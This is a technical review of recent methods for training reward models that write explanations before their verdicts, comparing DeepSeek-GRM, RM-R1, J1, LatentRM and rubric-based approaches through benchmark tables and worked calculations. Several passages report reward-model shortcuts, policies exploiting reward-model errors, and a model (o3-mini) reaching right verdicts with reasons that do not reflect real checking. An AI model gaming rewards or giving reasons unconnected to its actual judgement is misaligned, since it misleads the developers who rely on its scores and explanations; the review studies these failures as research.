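*Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes DeepSeek-GRM, which generates its explanations online. The main version starts from Gemma-2-27B. It reads all the answers to a prompt, writes principles for judging them, comments on each answer, and grades each from 1 to 10. The training reward is 1 if the best answer gets a higher grade than every other answer, and −1 otherwise, including ties.

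Before the online phase, the model learns to imitate a fixed set of explanations. Liu, Wang and colleagues sampled these from pretrained models and removed those whose grades contradicted the label. They also removed prompts on which every sample was right, which would have produced groups with uniform rewards in GRPO. For some samples, they showed the pretrained models the best answer and noticed that the resulting explanations sometimes took shortcuts, especially on reasoning tasks.

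Because they tested each phase separately, their results allow a direct comparison of imitation and online training. The table gives average accuracy over RewardBench, the two parts of PPE, and RMB, a test set for helpfulness and harmlessness:

| | No online phase | Online phase |
|---|---|---|
| No stored explanations | 66.1 | 68.7 |
| Imitation of stored explanations | 68.8 | 69.9 |

Liu, Wang and colleagues emphasise the rise from 66.1 to 68.7 as a sign of how important online training is, but imitation alone achieved the same improvement. Adding the online phase to imitation raised overall accuracy by only 1.1 points. The gains were 2.0 points on RMB and 1.5 on RewardBench, but only 0.6 on PPE's human votes and 0.2 on its correctness labels.

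They also trained a scalar model and a version of Ankner and colleagues' method from the same base model, with all the training data that these methods could use:

| Model based on Gemma-2-27B | RewardBench | RMB | PPE human preference | PPE Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar, no explanation | 81.7 | 57.9 | 68.3 | 66.7 |
| Scalar score after an explanation | 82.0 | 63.4 | 67.1 | 62.4 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, one explanation | 86.0 | 69.0 | 64.7 | 59.8 |
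| DeepSeek-GRM, 32 explanations | 88.5 | 69.0 | 65.3 | 60.4 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, 32 explanations, filtered | 90.4 | 70.3 | 67.2 | 63.2 |

DeepSeek-GRM did much better than the scalar model on RewardBench and RMB, but worse on human votes and on correctness. The lower score on correctness is surprising, since written reasoning usually helps most there. Liu, Wang and colleagues suggest that scalar models pick up hidden features of reasoning problems, and that DeepSeek-GRM needs stronger reasoning to check answers thoroughly. The scalar model's 3.6-point lead on human votes is evidence against a general benefit from explanations.

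### Voting over several explanations

The last two rows of the table come from voting. DeepSeek-GRM writes 32 sets of principles, comments and grades, with the answers in a new order each time, and the answer with the highest total wins. Two answers that both get 8 in one sample may end up with totals of 243 and 236, so voting also breaks ties. Voting raised accuracy on human votes by only 0.6 points, so ties can't explain much of the gap between DeepSeek-GRM and the scalar model.

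Liu, Wang and colleagues report that voting over eight samples raises accuracy by 2.7 points, a larger gain than voting gives the other methods they tried. They measure this gain from 67.9, the average accuracy of a single random sample. When the model always picks the most probable word instead of sampling, it scores 69.9, and voting over eight samples improves on that by only 0.7 points.

Filtering the samples before voting raises overall accuracy further, from 71.0 to 72.8. The filter is a scalar model that reads each explanation and predicts whether its grades match the preference label, and only the higher-scoring half of the samples are used in the vote. However, because the filter is trained on preference labels, it may also be scoring the answers themselves, so the gain doesn't necessarily come from selecting good explanations.

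### RM-R1 and training on labels alone

The scalar model that Liu, Wang and colleagues compared with DeepSeek-GRM doesn't generate explanations, but it also has a different output layer. In *RM-R1*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) removed the difference in output layer by training the same generative model to give its verdict immediately. Their main comparisons use Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct.

RM-R1 first decides whether a prompt is a reasoning task or ordinary chat. For a reasoning task, it solves the problem and then checks both answers against its solution. For chat, it writes a rubric with weighted criteria and applies it. GRPO samples seven outputs for each pair of answers and gives a reward of 1 for a right verdict and −1 for a wrong one. Each batch contains 1,024 pairs, so the model writes 7,168 explanations before the next set of updates.

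The roughly 72,000 training pairs cover chat, safety, mathematics and code. Chen and colleagues left out one large subset because a stray formatting marker appeared only in its rejected answers. They used about 8,700 pairs to first train the model to imitate a teacher, and the rest for GRPO. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the teacher explanations, about a quarter of which reached the wrong verdict. OpenAI's o3 was given the right answers and rewrote the incorrect explanations, so label leakage may affect this part of the data.

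| Training | Pairs | Writes an explanation | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RMB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 9,000 | No | 88.8 | 74.8 | 66.9 |
| Teacher explanations | 9,000 | Yes | 89.0 | 76.3 | 72.0 |
| Labels only | All | No | 90.9 | 75.4 | 65.9 |
| Teacher explanations, then labels only | All | No | 91.2 | 76.7 | 65.4 |
| Teacher explanations, then GRPO | All | Yes | 91.4 | 79.1 | 73.0 |

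With all the data, the full method beat training on labels alone by 0.5 points on RewardBench, 3.7 on RM-Bench and 7.1 on RMB. In Ankner and colleagues' study, the model with explanations had also learned from a teacher, so either could have caused its gains. The fourth row shows a model that learned from the teacher but gave its verdict immediately. It gained little on any test and did slightly worse on RMB. The benefit therefore seems to depend on writing the explanation, although the later training on labels may have erased some of what the teacher taught.

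The model made most of its gain on RMB while imitating 9,000 teacher explanations. GRPO then added 2.4 points on RewardBench, 2.8 on RM-Bench and 1.0 on RMB, but it used about seven times as many pairs as the imitation phase. Training on labels alone gained 2.1 points on RewardBench from the additional pairs, so GRPO's gain there is about what more data would bring without it. On RM-Bench and RMB, more labels alone helped little or did harm, so GRPO's gains there came from more than the extra data.

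Chen and colleagues also ran GRPO without a teacher and tested the resulting models on RewardBench. The untrained model scored 85.8 percent, and GRPO raised this to 89.5. Instructions to write a rubric or a solution brought it to 90.1, and having the model classify the task first brought it to 90.8. Without a teacher, then, models trained online to explain their verdicts were no more accurate on RewardBench than a model trained on labels alone, which scored 90.9 percent.

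They conclude that reinforcement learning by itself is not enough, but adding a teacher improved on the best version without one by only 0.6 points. The teacher may matter more for stability. In a run with a 14B model and no teacher, the reward dropped sharply near the end of training, whereas it rose smoothly when the model had first imitated the teacher.

One example in the RM-R1 paper compares two lists of symptoms of sickle cell disease. The model trained without a teacher preferred the longer list because it was comprehensive and well organised. RM-R1 gave accuracy a weight of 40 percent and correctly chose the other list. However, it counted vision loss as an error, although the disease can damage the retina, so a correct verdict can rest partly on a bad reason.

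Chen and colleagues did not test their models on PPE's human votes, so it is unclear how far these gains extend to predicting ordinary human preferences.

### J1 and rounds of stored explanations

*J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares online and stored explanations more closely. J1 was trained on the same 22,000 pairs as an earlier model, EvalPlanner, which used two rounds of DPO. Because DPO also trains on both good and bad explanations, learning from both can't by itself explain J1's advantage over EvalPlanner.

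J1 trains on pairs of answers that no person labelled. For 17,000 real user prompts, a language model altered the prompt and answered the altered version, and that answer counts as the worse one. For another 5,000 prompts, from MATH, the worse answer is a wrong solution. J1 generates reasoning and a verdict, and receives a reward of 1 if the verdict is right and 0 if not. Each pair appears in both orders within the same batch, to discourage J1 from favouring an answer because of its position.

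The table gives accuracy in percent. A JudgeBench verdict counts only if it is right in both orders.

| Model | PPE human preference | PPE Correctness | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, untrained | 56.4 | 54.7 | 69.5 | 54.0 | 32.3 |
| EvalPlanner 8B, two rounds | 55.5 | 53.0 | 83.0 | 68.1 | 30.2 |
| J1 8B, online | 60.3 | 59.2 | 85.7 | 73.4 | 42.0 |
| Llama 70B, untrained | 65.9 | 65.7 | 85.4 | 69.5 | 48.6 |
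| EvalPlanner 70B, two rounds | 65.6 | 70.2 | 93.8 | 82.1 | 56.6 |
| J1 70B, online | 66.3 | 72.9 | 93.3 | 82.7 | 60.0 |

At 8B, online training was better on every test, by 2.7 to 11.8 points. At 70B the advantage was much smaller, and EvalPlanner was slightly ahead on RewardBench. (The gap is wider still in a comparison of 4B reward models, covered later with the policies trained on them, where online GRPO reached 83.2 percent, imitation of stored reasoning 64.7 and the untrained model 60.0.)

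Two other differences between J1 and EvalPlanner seem to matter less. With EvalPlanner's style of prompt, which calls for an evaluation plan first, some of J1's 8B scores rose and others fell, none by more than 2.3 points. With each pair shown in only one order, J1 still scored 58.3 percent on PPE Correctness, although its JudgeBench score fell to 36.6.

Another of Whitehouse and colleagues' tests suggests how much results vary by chance. They found that adding a negative reward for wrong verdicts made the 8B model slightly worse. But GRPO's reward scaling cancels such a change, so the two versions should differ only by chance, unless outputs without a readable verdict got a separate reward. JudgeBench accuracy rose by 2.9 points and RM-Bench accuracy fell by 2.6, while the PPE and RewardBench scores moved by 0.3 points or less. Judging by these differences, J1's lead over EvalPlanner on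 JudgeBench at 70B could be chance, but its lead on PPE Correctness probably isn't.

PPE also measures human preference and correctness separately. Compared with the untrained model, J1 70B gained 7.2 points on correctness but only 0.4 on human votes. The 8B model gained 4.5 points on correctness and 3.9 on human votes. Since the training pairs contain no human preferences, the 70B model could learn from them to notice errors and answers that miss the prompt, but little about what else people like. The comparison also doesn't show that explanations are necessary, because both the trained and untrained models write them.

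Whitehouse and colleagues trained another version to write an explanation and a grade for each answer separately. Both outputs earn the reward if the preferred answer gets the higher grade. The order of the answers can't affect this model's grades, but it can give both answers the same grade. With 8B parameters, it ranked 53.8 percent of PPE Correctness pairs correctly, while the best pairwise version was right in both orders on 43.9 percent. With 70B, the figures were 65.0 and 61.2 percent.

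### The starting model

Several of these methods teach the model to reason before reinforcement learning begins. *Think-RM* (2025) first trains the model to imitate long chains of thought, then applies reinforcement learning with a rule-based reward.

Wang and colleagues applied an approach like DeepSeek-GRM's to the human preferences in HelpSteer3. Training was unsuccessful when they started from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, so they switched to Llama-3.3-Nemotron-Super-49B-v1, a related model that had already learned to reason. They concluded that this kind of reward model has to think before responding.

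However, J1 70B started from the same Llama model, and its training worked without a teacher. Gemma-2-27B also improved through online training without stored explanations. Online training can therefore work on models that don't already reason at length. The labels may explain part of the difference in results, since J1's pairs contained a constructed error and HelpSteer3's often don't. But the prompts and other training details also differed.

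### Comparisons between published models

Leaderboard results are more favourable to explanations trained online, but they compare models with different sizes, starting points and training data. The best version of RM-R1 averages 81.5 percent over RewardBench, RM-Bench and RMB, ahead of 78.8 for INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, a scalar model more than twice its size. This lead comes entirely from RM-Bench, where RM-R1 scores 83.9 percent against 70.9. INF-ORM is ahead on the other two tests, with 95.1 against 90.9 on RewardBench. This version of RM-R1 also started from a model already trained to imitate 800,000 examples from DeepSeek-R1, so it may have had much of its skill in mathematics and code before it was trained as a judge.

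On PPE Correctness, J1 70B scores 72.9 percent and the 27B scalar model from the DeepSeek-GRM study scores 66.7 percent. On PPE's human votes, the scalar model scores highest of the three models compared, with 68.3 percent. DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, scores 68.0 percent, and J1 70B scores 67.0 percent with 32 explanations per pair.

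## Training the explanation and the score together

RM-R1 and J1 learned from verdict rewards, which are the same whether an explanation strongly favors one answer or barely favors it. LatentRM, the method of Lee and colleagues, uses a reward that reflects this difference. Its writer explains the merits of all the answers to a prompt, and its scorer reads the explanation and gives each answer a number. The writer's reward is the log-probability that the scorer assigns to the recorded ranking.

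### The writer and the scorer

The writer first lists criteria in order of priority. For a logic problem, for example, it ranks a correct final answer above presentation. It then assesses each answer, comparing it with the others where that helps, and grades it from 0.0 to 10.0.

The scorer starts as a copy of the writer with a numerical output layer. It reads the prompt, the answers and the explanation, and scores each answer just before that answer's written grade, so it can't copy the grade. But it can probably predict the grade, because the writer it was copied from generates the grade at that point.

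For two answers, the Bradley-Terry formula turns the scores into a probability. For longer lists, Lee and colleagues use its generalisation, the Plackett-Luce model, which treats a ranking as a series of choices: first the best of all the answers, then the best of those that remain. If three answers score 2, 1 and 0, the probability of ranking them in that order is

e²/(e² + e¹ + e⁰) × e¹/(e¹ + e⁰) = 0.665 × 0.731 = 0.486

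Random guessing would give each of the six possible orders a probability of 0.167.

### The likelihood and its lower bound

Let x stand for the prompt and its answers, y for the recorded ranking, and z for an explanation. The writer, with weights θ, produces z with probability p_θ(z|x). The scorer, with weights φ, then gives the recorded ranking the probability p_φ(y|x, z). The training data contains x and y but no explanations, which makes z a latent variable, hence the name LatentRM. To find the probability that the two models together give to y, one has to average over everything the writer might have written:

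log p(y|x) = log E[p_φ(y|x, z)], with z sampled from p_θ(z|x)

Training should make this marginal likelihood as high as possible, but no one can average over every possible text, and taking the logarithm of an average over a few samples gives a biased estimate. Lee and colleagues therefore swap the two operations. Because the logarithm curves downwards, the average of the logarithms is never higher than the logarithm of the average (Jensen's inequality):

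log E[p_φ(y|x, z)] ≥ E[log p_φ(y|x, z)]

LatentRM maximises the right-hand side. Suppose the writer has four possible explanations, all equally likely, and the scorer gives the true label a probability of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 or 0.3, depending on which explanation it reads. The average probability is 0.65, and its logarithm is −0.431. The average of the four logarithms is −0.511, so the bound is 0.080 too low.

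*Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the same bound to train models on mathematics. It shows that the gap equals a Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it compares how often the writer produces each explanation with how likely each one is once the label is known. In the example, the writer produces each explanation 25 percent of the time, but given the label, the probabilities range from 35 percent for the best explanation to 12 percent for the worst. The gap disappears if every explanation gives the label the same probability.

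Averaging the true label's probability over several explanations before taking the logarithm gives a tighter bound. With two explanations at a time, the bound in the example rises to −0.467. Tang and colleagues found that tighter bounds generally worked better in training, although the gradients become noisier. LatentRM keeps the simple bound. A good argument for this is that when a reward model writes one explanation per prompt, its average log-probability for the true label is exactly that bound. The marginal likelihood describes a model that averages its predictions over many explanations, which takes far more compute.

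### Why the writer doesn't see the label

The standard way to tighten such a bound is to train a further model, q, that sees the label and proposes explanations for it. The bound then becomes:

E[log p_φ(y|x, z)] − KL(q(z|x, y) ‖ p_θ(z|x)), with z sampled from q

The second term penalises explanations that the writer would have been unlikely to produce without access to the label. Lee and colleagues decided against using a separate q that sees the label, because that would mean training another large language model, which might learn to justify any label it receives. They use the writer itself as q, so the penalty is zero and only the simple bound remains. The label then affects the writer only through the reward, so the explanations can't leak it.

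In *RationalRewards*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026) made the opposite choice for a reward model that judges generated images. A teacher model with 32 billion parameters sees which image people preferred and explains why. Wang and colleagues keep the explanation only if the teacher can recover the preference from it without seeing the label. About 72 percent pass. A model with 8 billion parameters then learns to write these explanations without seeing the label. It agreed with human preferences on 64.2 percent of text-to-image pairs in one test set, compared with 57.4 percent for a model that simply imitated the teacher. On a test of image editing, the scores were 80.1 and 62.8 percent.

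The filter can't detect when an explanation leaks the human preference, because the explanations name a winner for each criterion and the teacher can infer the preference from the text without looking at the images. The comparison is also weak evidence about the effect of explanations. The weaker model was apparently trained on the teacher's judgments without the human labels, so the labels alone could account for much of the gain.

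### One training step

At each step, LatentRM's writer samples eight explanations per example, but the four above are enough to show the calculation. Subtracting the average reward, −0.511, from an explanation's reward gives its advantage. The table compares this with a verdict reward that counts any probability above 0.5 as right:

| Probability of the true label | Log reward | Advantage | Verdict reward | Advantage from verdict reward |
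|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −0.11 | +0.41 | 1 | +0.25 |
| 0.8 | −0.22 | +0.29 | 1 | +0.25 |
| 0.6 | −0.51 | 0.00 | 1 | +0.25 |
| 0.3 | −1.20 | −0.69 | 0 | −0.75 |

The verdict reward treats the first three explanations alike, whereas LatentRM makes the first two more probable, leaves the probability of the third unchanged, and makes the fourth less probable. The two methods differ more when the model is right every time. If the fourth explanation had led to a probability of 0.55, all the verdict rewards would have been equal and the model would have learned nothing from the group. The log rewards would still have produced advantages of +0.25, +0.14, −0.15 and −0.24.

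The two models then learn from the same explanations. Gradient ascent changes their weights in these directions, averaged over the samples:

writer: advantage × ∇ log p_θ(z|x)

scorer: ∇ log p_φ(y|x, z)

The scorer is trained with ordinary supervised learning. For a pair of answers, the fourth explanation has a weight of 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 and the first only 0.1. The scorer therefore learns most from the explanations that led it to wrong predictions, while the writer learns to produce fewer explanations like them. Because the scorer trains on the current writer's explanations, it avoids the mismatch that made Critique-out-Loud perform worse when its scorer trained on a teacher's explanations.

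Unlike GRPO, LatentRM doesn't divide the advantages by their standard deviation. If eight explanations lead to almost the same probability, the writer hardly changes, whereas GRPO would magnify the small differences. An explanation in the wrong format gets an advantage one point below the worst valid one, which would be −1.69 in the example. Lee and colleagues report that training both models from the first step was stable and that the scorer didn't need to be trained first.

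This objective rewards an explanation for helping one particular scorer. It doesn't require the explanation to be true or its written grades to be right, and text that helps the scorer might mislead a person.

### Tests on the training collections

Lee and colleagues trained LatentRM and three comparison models, all starting from Qwen3-4B-Instruct:

- The scalar model reads one answer at a time and writes nothing.
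- The generative model explains and grades all the answers together, and learns online from how well its grades match the recorded ranking.
- The model with separate rewards has a writer and a scorer like LatentRM's, but its writer learns from its own grades, as the generative model does, instead of from the scorer's predictions.

The training data came from five collections. At least half of the initial 80,000 examples came from UltraFeedback and OpenMathReasoning, a set of mathematics problems. The rest came from the science and programming parts of HelpSteer3, the safety collection WildGuard, and OffsetBias, which targets biases that mislead judges. After filtering, Lee and colleagues held out a tenth of the remaining examples as a test set.

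They measured the results with Kendall's tau, a rank correlation equal to the share of answer pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. With two answers per prompt and no ties, a tau of 0.6 corresponds to 80 percent accuracy.

| Model | HelpSteer3 | UltraFeedback | OpenMathReasoning | WildGuard | OffsetBias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar | 0.600 | 0.649 | 0.606 | 0.929 | 0.807 |
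| Generative, untrained | 0.506 | 0.592 | 0.398 | 0.496 | 0.676 |
| Generative, trained | 0.470 | 0.586 | 0.541 | 0.758 | 0.702 |
| Separate rewards | 0.706 | 0.655 | 0.677 | 0.875 | 0.866 |
| LatentRM | 0.712 | 0.662 | 0.685 | 0.850 | 0.887 |

The HelpSteer3 column is the most relevant because people labeled its data. LatentRM was 85.6 percent accurate there, compared with 80.0 percent for the scalar model, a difference of 27 of the 480 test pairs. However, these are science and programming questions, where checking an answer matters more than usual. On UltraFeedback, which was labeled by a language model, the correlation rose only from 0.649 to 0.662.

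On WildGuard, the scalar model was more accurate than LatentRM, at 96.5 percent against 92.5 percent. Lee and colleagues suspect that LatentRM did worse because it concentrated on UltraFeedback and OpenMathReasoning, which supplied 70 percent of the training data. But the scalar model learned from the same mixture, so the mixture can't be the whole explanation. On RM-Bench's safety pairs, the two models did about equally well, with LatentRM at 95.1 percent and the scalar model at 94.8 percent.

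The way Lee and colleagues filtered the data may have affected all of these results. Before dividing the examples into training and test sets, they trained small networks to predict the labels from simple text features, and discarded the 40 percent of examples that these networks predicted most easily. This was meant to remove misleading surface patterns, but people may really prefer a shorter or better formatted answer, and the filter would tend to remove examples that show this preference. The remaining test examples probably favour a model that reasons about content.

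### Results on RM-Bench and PPE Correctness

Lee and colleagues also tested the models on two sets outside the training collections. The table gives accuracy in percent. In RM-Bench's easy comparisons, the correct answer has the more attractive style, and in its hard ones, the wrong answer does.

| Model | RM-Bench | Easy | Hard | PPE Correctness | Mathematics (MATH) | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
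| Scalar | 75.7 | 86.7 | 61.6 | 65.8 | 76.1 | 64.1 |
| Generative, untrained | 77.8 | 86.9 | 66.7 | 67.2 | 89.0 | 53.2 |
| Generative, trained | 81.3 | 86.2 | 75.9 | 64.0 | 85.6 | 52.3 |
| Separate rewards | 81.7 | 82.0 | 80.1 | 71.9 | 92.2 | 56.3 |
| LatentRM | 82.8 | 83.5 | 81.3 | 72.1 | 92.7 | 55.4 |

LatentRM had the best average on both test sets. On RM-Bench, it scored almost 20 points higher than the scalar model on the hard comparisons but 3.2 points lower on the easy ones, as one would expect from a model that relies less on style. That is an improvement by RM-Bench's standard, because its labels depend on content alone. If readers also care about style, the same change could make a model worse at predicting their choices.

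On PPE's instruction-following questions, the scalar model beat the jointly trained model by 8.7 points. The untrained generative model was already 10.9 points behind the scalar model, so the gap existed before joint training. Perhaps a 4B model can't reliably check formal requirements, such as a word limit, for a whole list of answers at once.

The scalar model also scored each answer alone, while the other models saw the answers side by side. PPE Correctness provides five pairs per prompt, each with a right and a wrong answer, and Lee and colleagues merged these into a single list for the models that write. In a list of up to ten solutions to a mathematics problem, the right solutions all reach the same result, while the wrong ones may reach several, so a model could do well by favouring the most common result. Explanations may help a model identify that result, but a scalar model that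 read the whole list might identify it too. The comparison didn't include a scalar model that reads all the answers together without writing anything, so the results don't show how much of the advantage comes from explanations.

LatentRM also compares well with larger published models. On RM-Bench, it scores 82.7 percent, the same as J1 70B. Much of this is due to its starting model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which scores 77.8 percent without any training as a judge, more than the 73.4 percent of the trained J1 8B. On PPE Correctness, LatentRM scores 72.1 percent. Lee and colleagues list J1 70B at 70.2 percent, but Whitehouse and colleagues, who developed J1, report 72.9 percent.

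### How much the shared objective adds

The model with separate rewards is the best comparison for judging LatentRM's main idea, because only the writer's reward is meant to differ. Both models have the same two parts, are given the same lists, and sample new explanations at every step.

Most of the improvement over the generative model comes from adding a scorer. Over all the held-out examples, the rank correlation was 0.588 for the generative model's written grades, 0.706 for rewards from a separate scorer, and 0.712 for LatentRM, which trains both with a shared objective. On PPE Correctness, the corresponding scores were 64.0, 71.9 and 72.1 percent. On RM-Bench, however, adding a scorer gained 0.4 points and sharing the objective gained another 1.1.

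On HelpSteer3, the difference between 0.706 and 0.712 is one or two pairs out of 480. The gain was small even on the log-likelihood, which LatentRM maximises directly. The average over all examples rose from −1.053 to −1.031, so LatentRM gave the recorded ranking about 2 percent more probability. The scalar model's average was −1.175.

Because online training takes a lot of compute, Lee and colleagues ran each experiment once, with a single random seed. The two versions of J1 8B that should have differed only by chance were 2.6 points apart on RM-Bench, more than twice LatentRM's lead over separate rewards. But LatentRM was ahead in all four of RM-Bench's domains and on four of the five collections in the first table, so the lead may be real but small. The reward may not be the only cause of the lead. Lee and colleagues mention a penalty for drifting from the original model only for the comparison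 models, so LatentRM's writer may have been freer to change.

Other findings also suggest that a finer reward may not help much. *Language Models are Hidden Reasoners* (2024) had already proposed rewarding sampled reasoning with the log-probability of the correct answer, using one model both to reason and to answer. Tang and colleagues report that on mathematics problems this kind of reward was about as effective as checking whether the final answer was right. They found advantages mainly where answers are hard to check, as with long proofs. A preference verdict is easy to compare with its label, so reward models may be more like the mathematics problems than the long proofs.

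Lee and colleagues offer one piece of evidence that LatentRM's writer and scorer work together differently than they do with separate rewards. When the writer's grades put the worst answer above the best one, LatentRM's scorer often still ranked the answers correctly, and it did so more often than the scorer with separate rewards. They conclude that the scorer uses the reasoning in the explanation instead of copying the grades. But the scorer also reads the answers, so it could be ranking them correctly by ignoring what the writer wrote. Swapping or removing the explanations would help distinguish these possibilities.

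No other group seems to have replicated LatentRM yet. Lee and colleagues didn't report results on PPE's human votes, where DeepSeek-GRM had done worse than a scalar model.

### A short test with a policy

Lee and colleagues used each reward model to train a policy, again starting from Qwen3-4B-Instruct. Training lasted 100 GRPO steps, with 128 prompts per step and four answers per prompt. They then sampled 200 test prompts from each of the five collections and used another language model, Qwen3.7-plus, as a judge to compare the policies' answers. The win rates include a statistical correction for the judge's bias toward longer answers.

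| Opponent of the policy trained with LatentRM | Win rate for LatentRM's policy |
|---|---|
| Policy trained with the scalar model | 58.5% |
| Starting model, without this training | 56.9% |
| Policy trained with separate rewards | 52.0% |
| Policy trained with the generative model | 51.5% |

With 1,000 prompts, sampling error alone is about 1.6 points. The wins over the scalar model's policy and the starting model are well outside that range, but the other two wins could be due to chance. On the WildGuard and OffsetBias prompts, LatentRM's policy also did worse than the policy trained with separate rewards.

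The scalar model's policy lost to LatentRM's slightly more often than the untrained starting model did. Lee and colleagues interpret this as overoptimisation, in which a policy learns to exploit a reward model's mistakes and its answers get worse while their scores rise. The 1.6-point difference is too small to show that the policy got worse, but it does suggest that training with the scalar model brought little benefit. LatentRM's policy wrote the shortest answers of the four trained policies, averaging 1,289 tokens, so it didn't win by writing more.

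This is a limited test of whether better predictions lead to a better policy. The prompts came from the same collections as the reward models' training data, 100 steps gave the policy little time to find weaknesses in the reward model, and no person judged the answers. The generative model scored 8.1 points below LatentRM on PPE Correctness, but the policy trained with it did almost as well, which is some evidence against the idea that a more accurate reward model produces a better policy.

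### Training the two parts in turn

Other recent methods also train two parts to work together but divide the work differently. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents Rubric-ARM. One 8B model reads only the prompt and writes a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer. Another reads the rubric and both answers, explains how each answer meets the criteria, and chooses one. Both models learn from rewards based on that choice.

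Xu and colleagues argue that updating the judge and the rubric writer at once is unstable, because each has to learn while the other changes. They therefore alternate, training the judge while the rubric writer stays fixed and then the reverse. LatentRM's joint training is stable, though, possibly because its scorer learns by supervised training, which is less noisy than reinforcement learning, and its writer gets a graded reward rather than a right-or-wrong one.

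Their evidence also concerns which of the two models to train first, not whether taking turns works better than simultaneous updates. They prove, under an assumption about the sizes of the gradients, that the rubric writer's updates are noisier than the judge's early in training. They also show that average accuracy over ten tests is 74.8 percent when the judge is trained first and 72.4 percent when the rubric writer is. About 70 percent of that gap comes from a single test of precise instructions, where accuracy was 41.9 percent with the judge first and 24.4 percent with the rubric writer first. On HelpSteer3, training the rubric writer first was two points better.

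*RUBRIC-ARROW* (Jiang, Dong et al., 2026) adapts this method to score answers one at a time. The judge assesses whether an answer meets each criterion, and the score is the probability of "true" minus the probability of "false". This avoids many of the ties that yes-or-no decisions produce. On InfoBench pairs, the probabilities broke 98 of 140 ties in favour of the right answer, compared with 63 for random numbers. On IFBench pairs, they broke 68 of 115 ties correctly, compared with 67 for random numbers. The judge's confidence was therefore useful for breaking ties on InfoBench but apparently not on IFBench.

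Both methods improved predictions of human preference by a similar amount. On HelpSteer3, Rubric-ARM scored 69.8 percent, against 67.0 for an earlier model whose two parts were trained only to imitate prepared rubrics and judgements. Jiang and colleagues raised accuracy from 67.5 to 70.2 percent by adding the alternating phase to their imitation-trained model. These gains could come from training the two parts together, or from adding reinforcement learning to either part alone.

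Training one part while keeping the other fixed throughout would help to answer that. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) describes a method that keeps the judge fixed and trains only the rubric writer, using reinforcement learning. The reward is 1 if the judge gives the preferred answer a higher score, and 0 if the answers tie or the other one scores higher. As in LatentRM, the preference affects the reward but never appears in the writer's input.

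A model can also learn to write and score together without its scorer reading the written text. In *Joint Reward Modeling* (2026), a model for judging edited images has one output layer for scores and another for words, and learns to reproduce 200,000 critiques by GPT-5. The critiques are fixed in advance, and the model is not rewarded for writing ones that improve the scores. *Judging in Latent Space* (2026), by Yuan, Liang and colleagues, presents LatentGRM, which has a different aim from the similarly named LatentRM. It replaces the written explanation with a shorter sequence of numerical states, learned from prepared explanations. Over eight tests, with five votes per pair, its 8B version averaged 69.0 percent, against 68.1 for a model trained on the same data to write out its explanations. The words themselves may therefore matter less than the computation they make possible.

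## Rewarding explanations for matching human reasons

A reward model comparing two answers has only two possible verdicts, so if it writes an empty explanation and then guesses, it is right half the time. Whenever it is right, the verdict reward reinforces the empty explanation as strongly as a careful one. Lucky guesses are much rarer in mathematics, where the answer could be almost any number. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that language models almost never reached the right answer to a mathematics problem through a faulty solution. On HelpSteer3 pairs, however, the explanation missed the annotators' main points in 26 percent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's right verdicts and in 44 percent of those by a 7B version of RM-R1.

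GRPO should gradually make pure guessing rarer. If the other explanations in a group lead to the right verdict 75 percent of the time, guesses earn less than the group's average. Shortcuts are harder to remove. If choosing the longer answer and checking both answers are each right on 75 percent of the training pairs, they earn the same reward, even though the shortcut fails on any test where the longer answer is no better.

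In 2026, four research groups tried to solve this problem by also rewarding explanations for giving the right reasons. They took those reasons, as far as they could, from comments by HelpSteer3's human annotators.

### Counting the reasons that match

In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) from Alibaba's Qwen team turned the annotators' comments into checklists. They had GPT-5 split the comments on each pair into separate points, merge duplicates, drop anything vague or contradictory, and keep only points about faults. The resulting test set contains 1,000 pairs with three to seven points each.

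The model under test lists its five most important reasons and then gives its verdict. Another language model scores each human point on the checklist from 0 to 1, depending on how fully one of these reasons covers it. Each reason can count towards only one point, so a broad remark can't match several. The rationale consistency for that pair is the average score across the human points.

In one example, the prompt asks for advertisements for a game called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters. The annotators preferred answer B. They complained that A never names the game, uses hashtags and exceeds the limit, and that B leaves out the idea of playing in advance. OpenAI's o3 chose B and found three of these four points, so it scored 75 percent. The smaller o3-mini also chose B but scored zero. Its reasons were the emoji, the clear labels and B's statement that its advertisements were under 100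 characters, which o3-mini accepted without counting the characters.

Over the whole test set, o3-mini chose the preferred answer about as often as o3, but its rationale consistency was almost 50 percent lower. Even the best of 19 models scored only about 0.4 on rationale consistency. Wang, Liu and colleagues call o3-mini's pattern "deceptive alignment", a term that usually describes a model that hides its goals from its developers. Their measure shows only that the model's stated reasons differ from the annotators', and can't detect whether the model is hiding anything. Some of the unmatched reasons may also be good ones that the annotators didn't write down.

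### What verdict-only training does to explanations

Wang, Liu and colleagues then used GRPO to train Qwen3 models on HelpSteer3, first with the verdict reward alone. Rationale consistency fell from 0.251 to 0.211 on the HelpSteer3 checklists. It also fell from 0.239 to 0.168 on 207 pairs of creative texts, for which other annotators had supplied the reasons. The share of reasons that praised one answer without comparing it to the other rose from 18 to 62 percent. The model had apparently stopped making careful checks because it could get the same reward by using simpler cues.

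Their remedy multiplies the verdict reward by a score for the reasons. This score is the average precision, a measure from information retrieval that depends on where in the list the matches occur. Suppose the checklist has four points and the model's first and third reasons match. The precision is 1/1 at the first match and 2/3 at the second, so the score is

(1/1 + 2/3) / 4 = 0.42

If the same two matches came fourth and fifth, the score would be (1/4 + 2/5) / 4 = 0.16. The model therefore scores higher if it names the important reasons first. The score is 0 if the verdict is wrong or if none of the reasons match.

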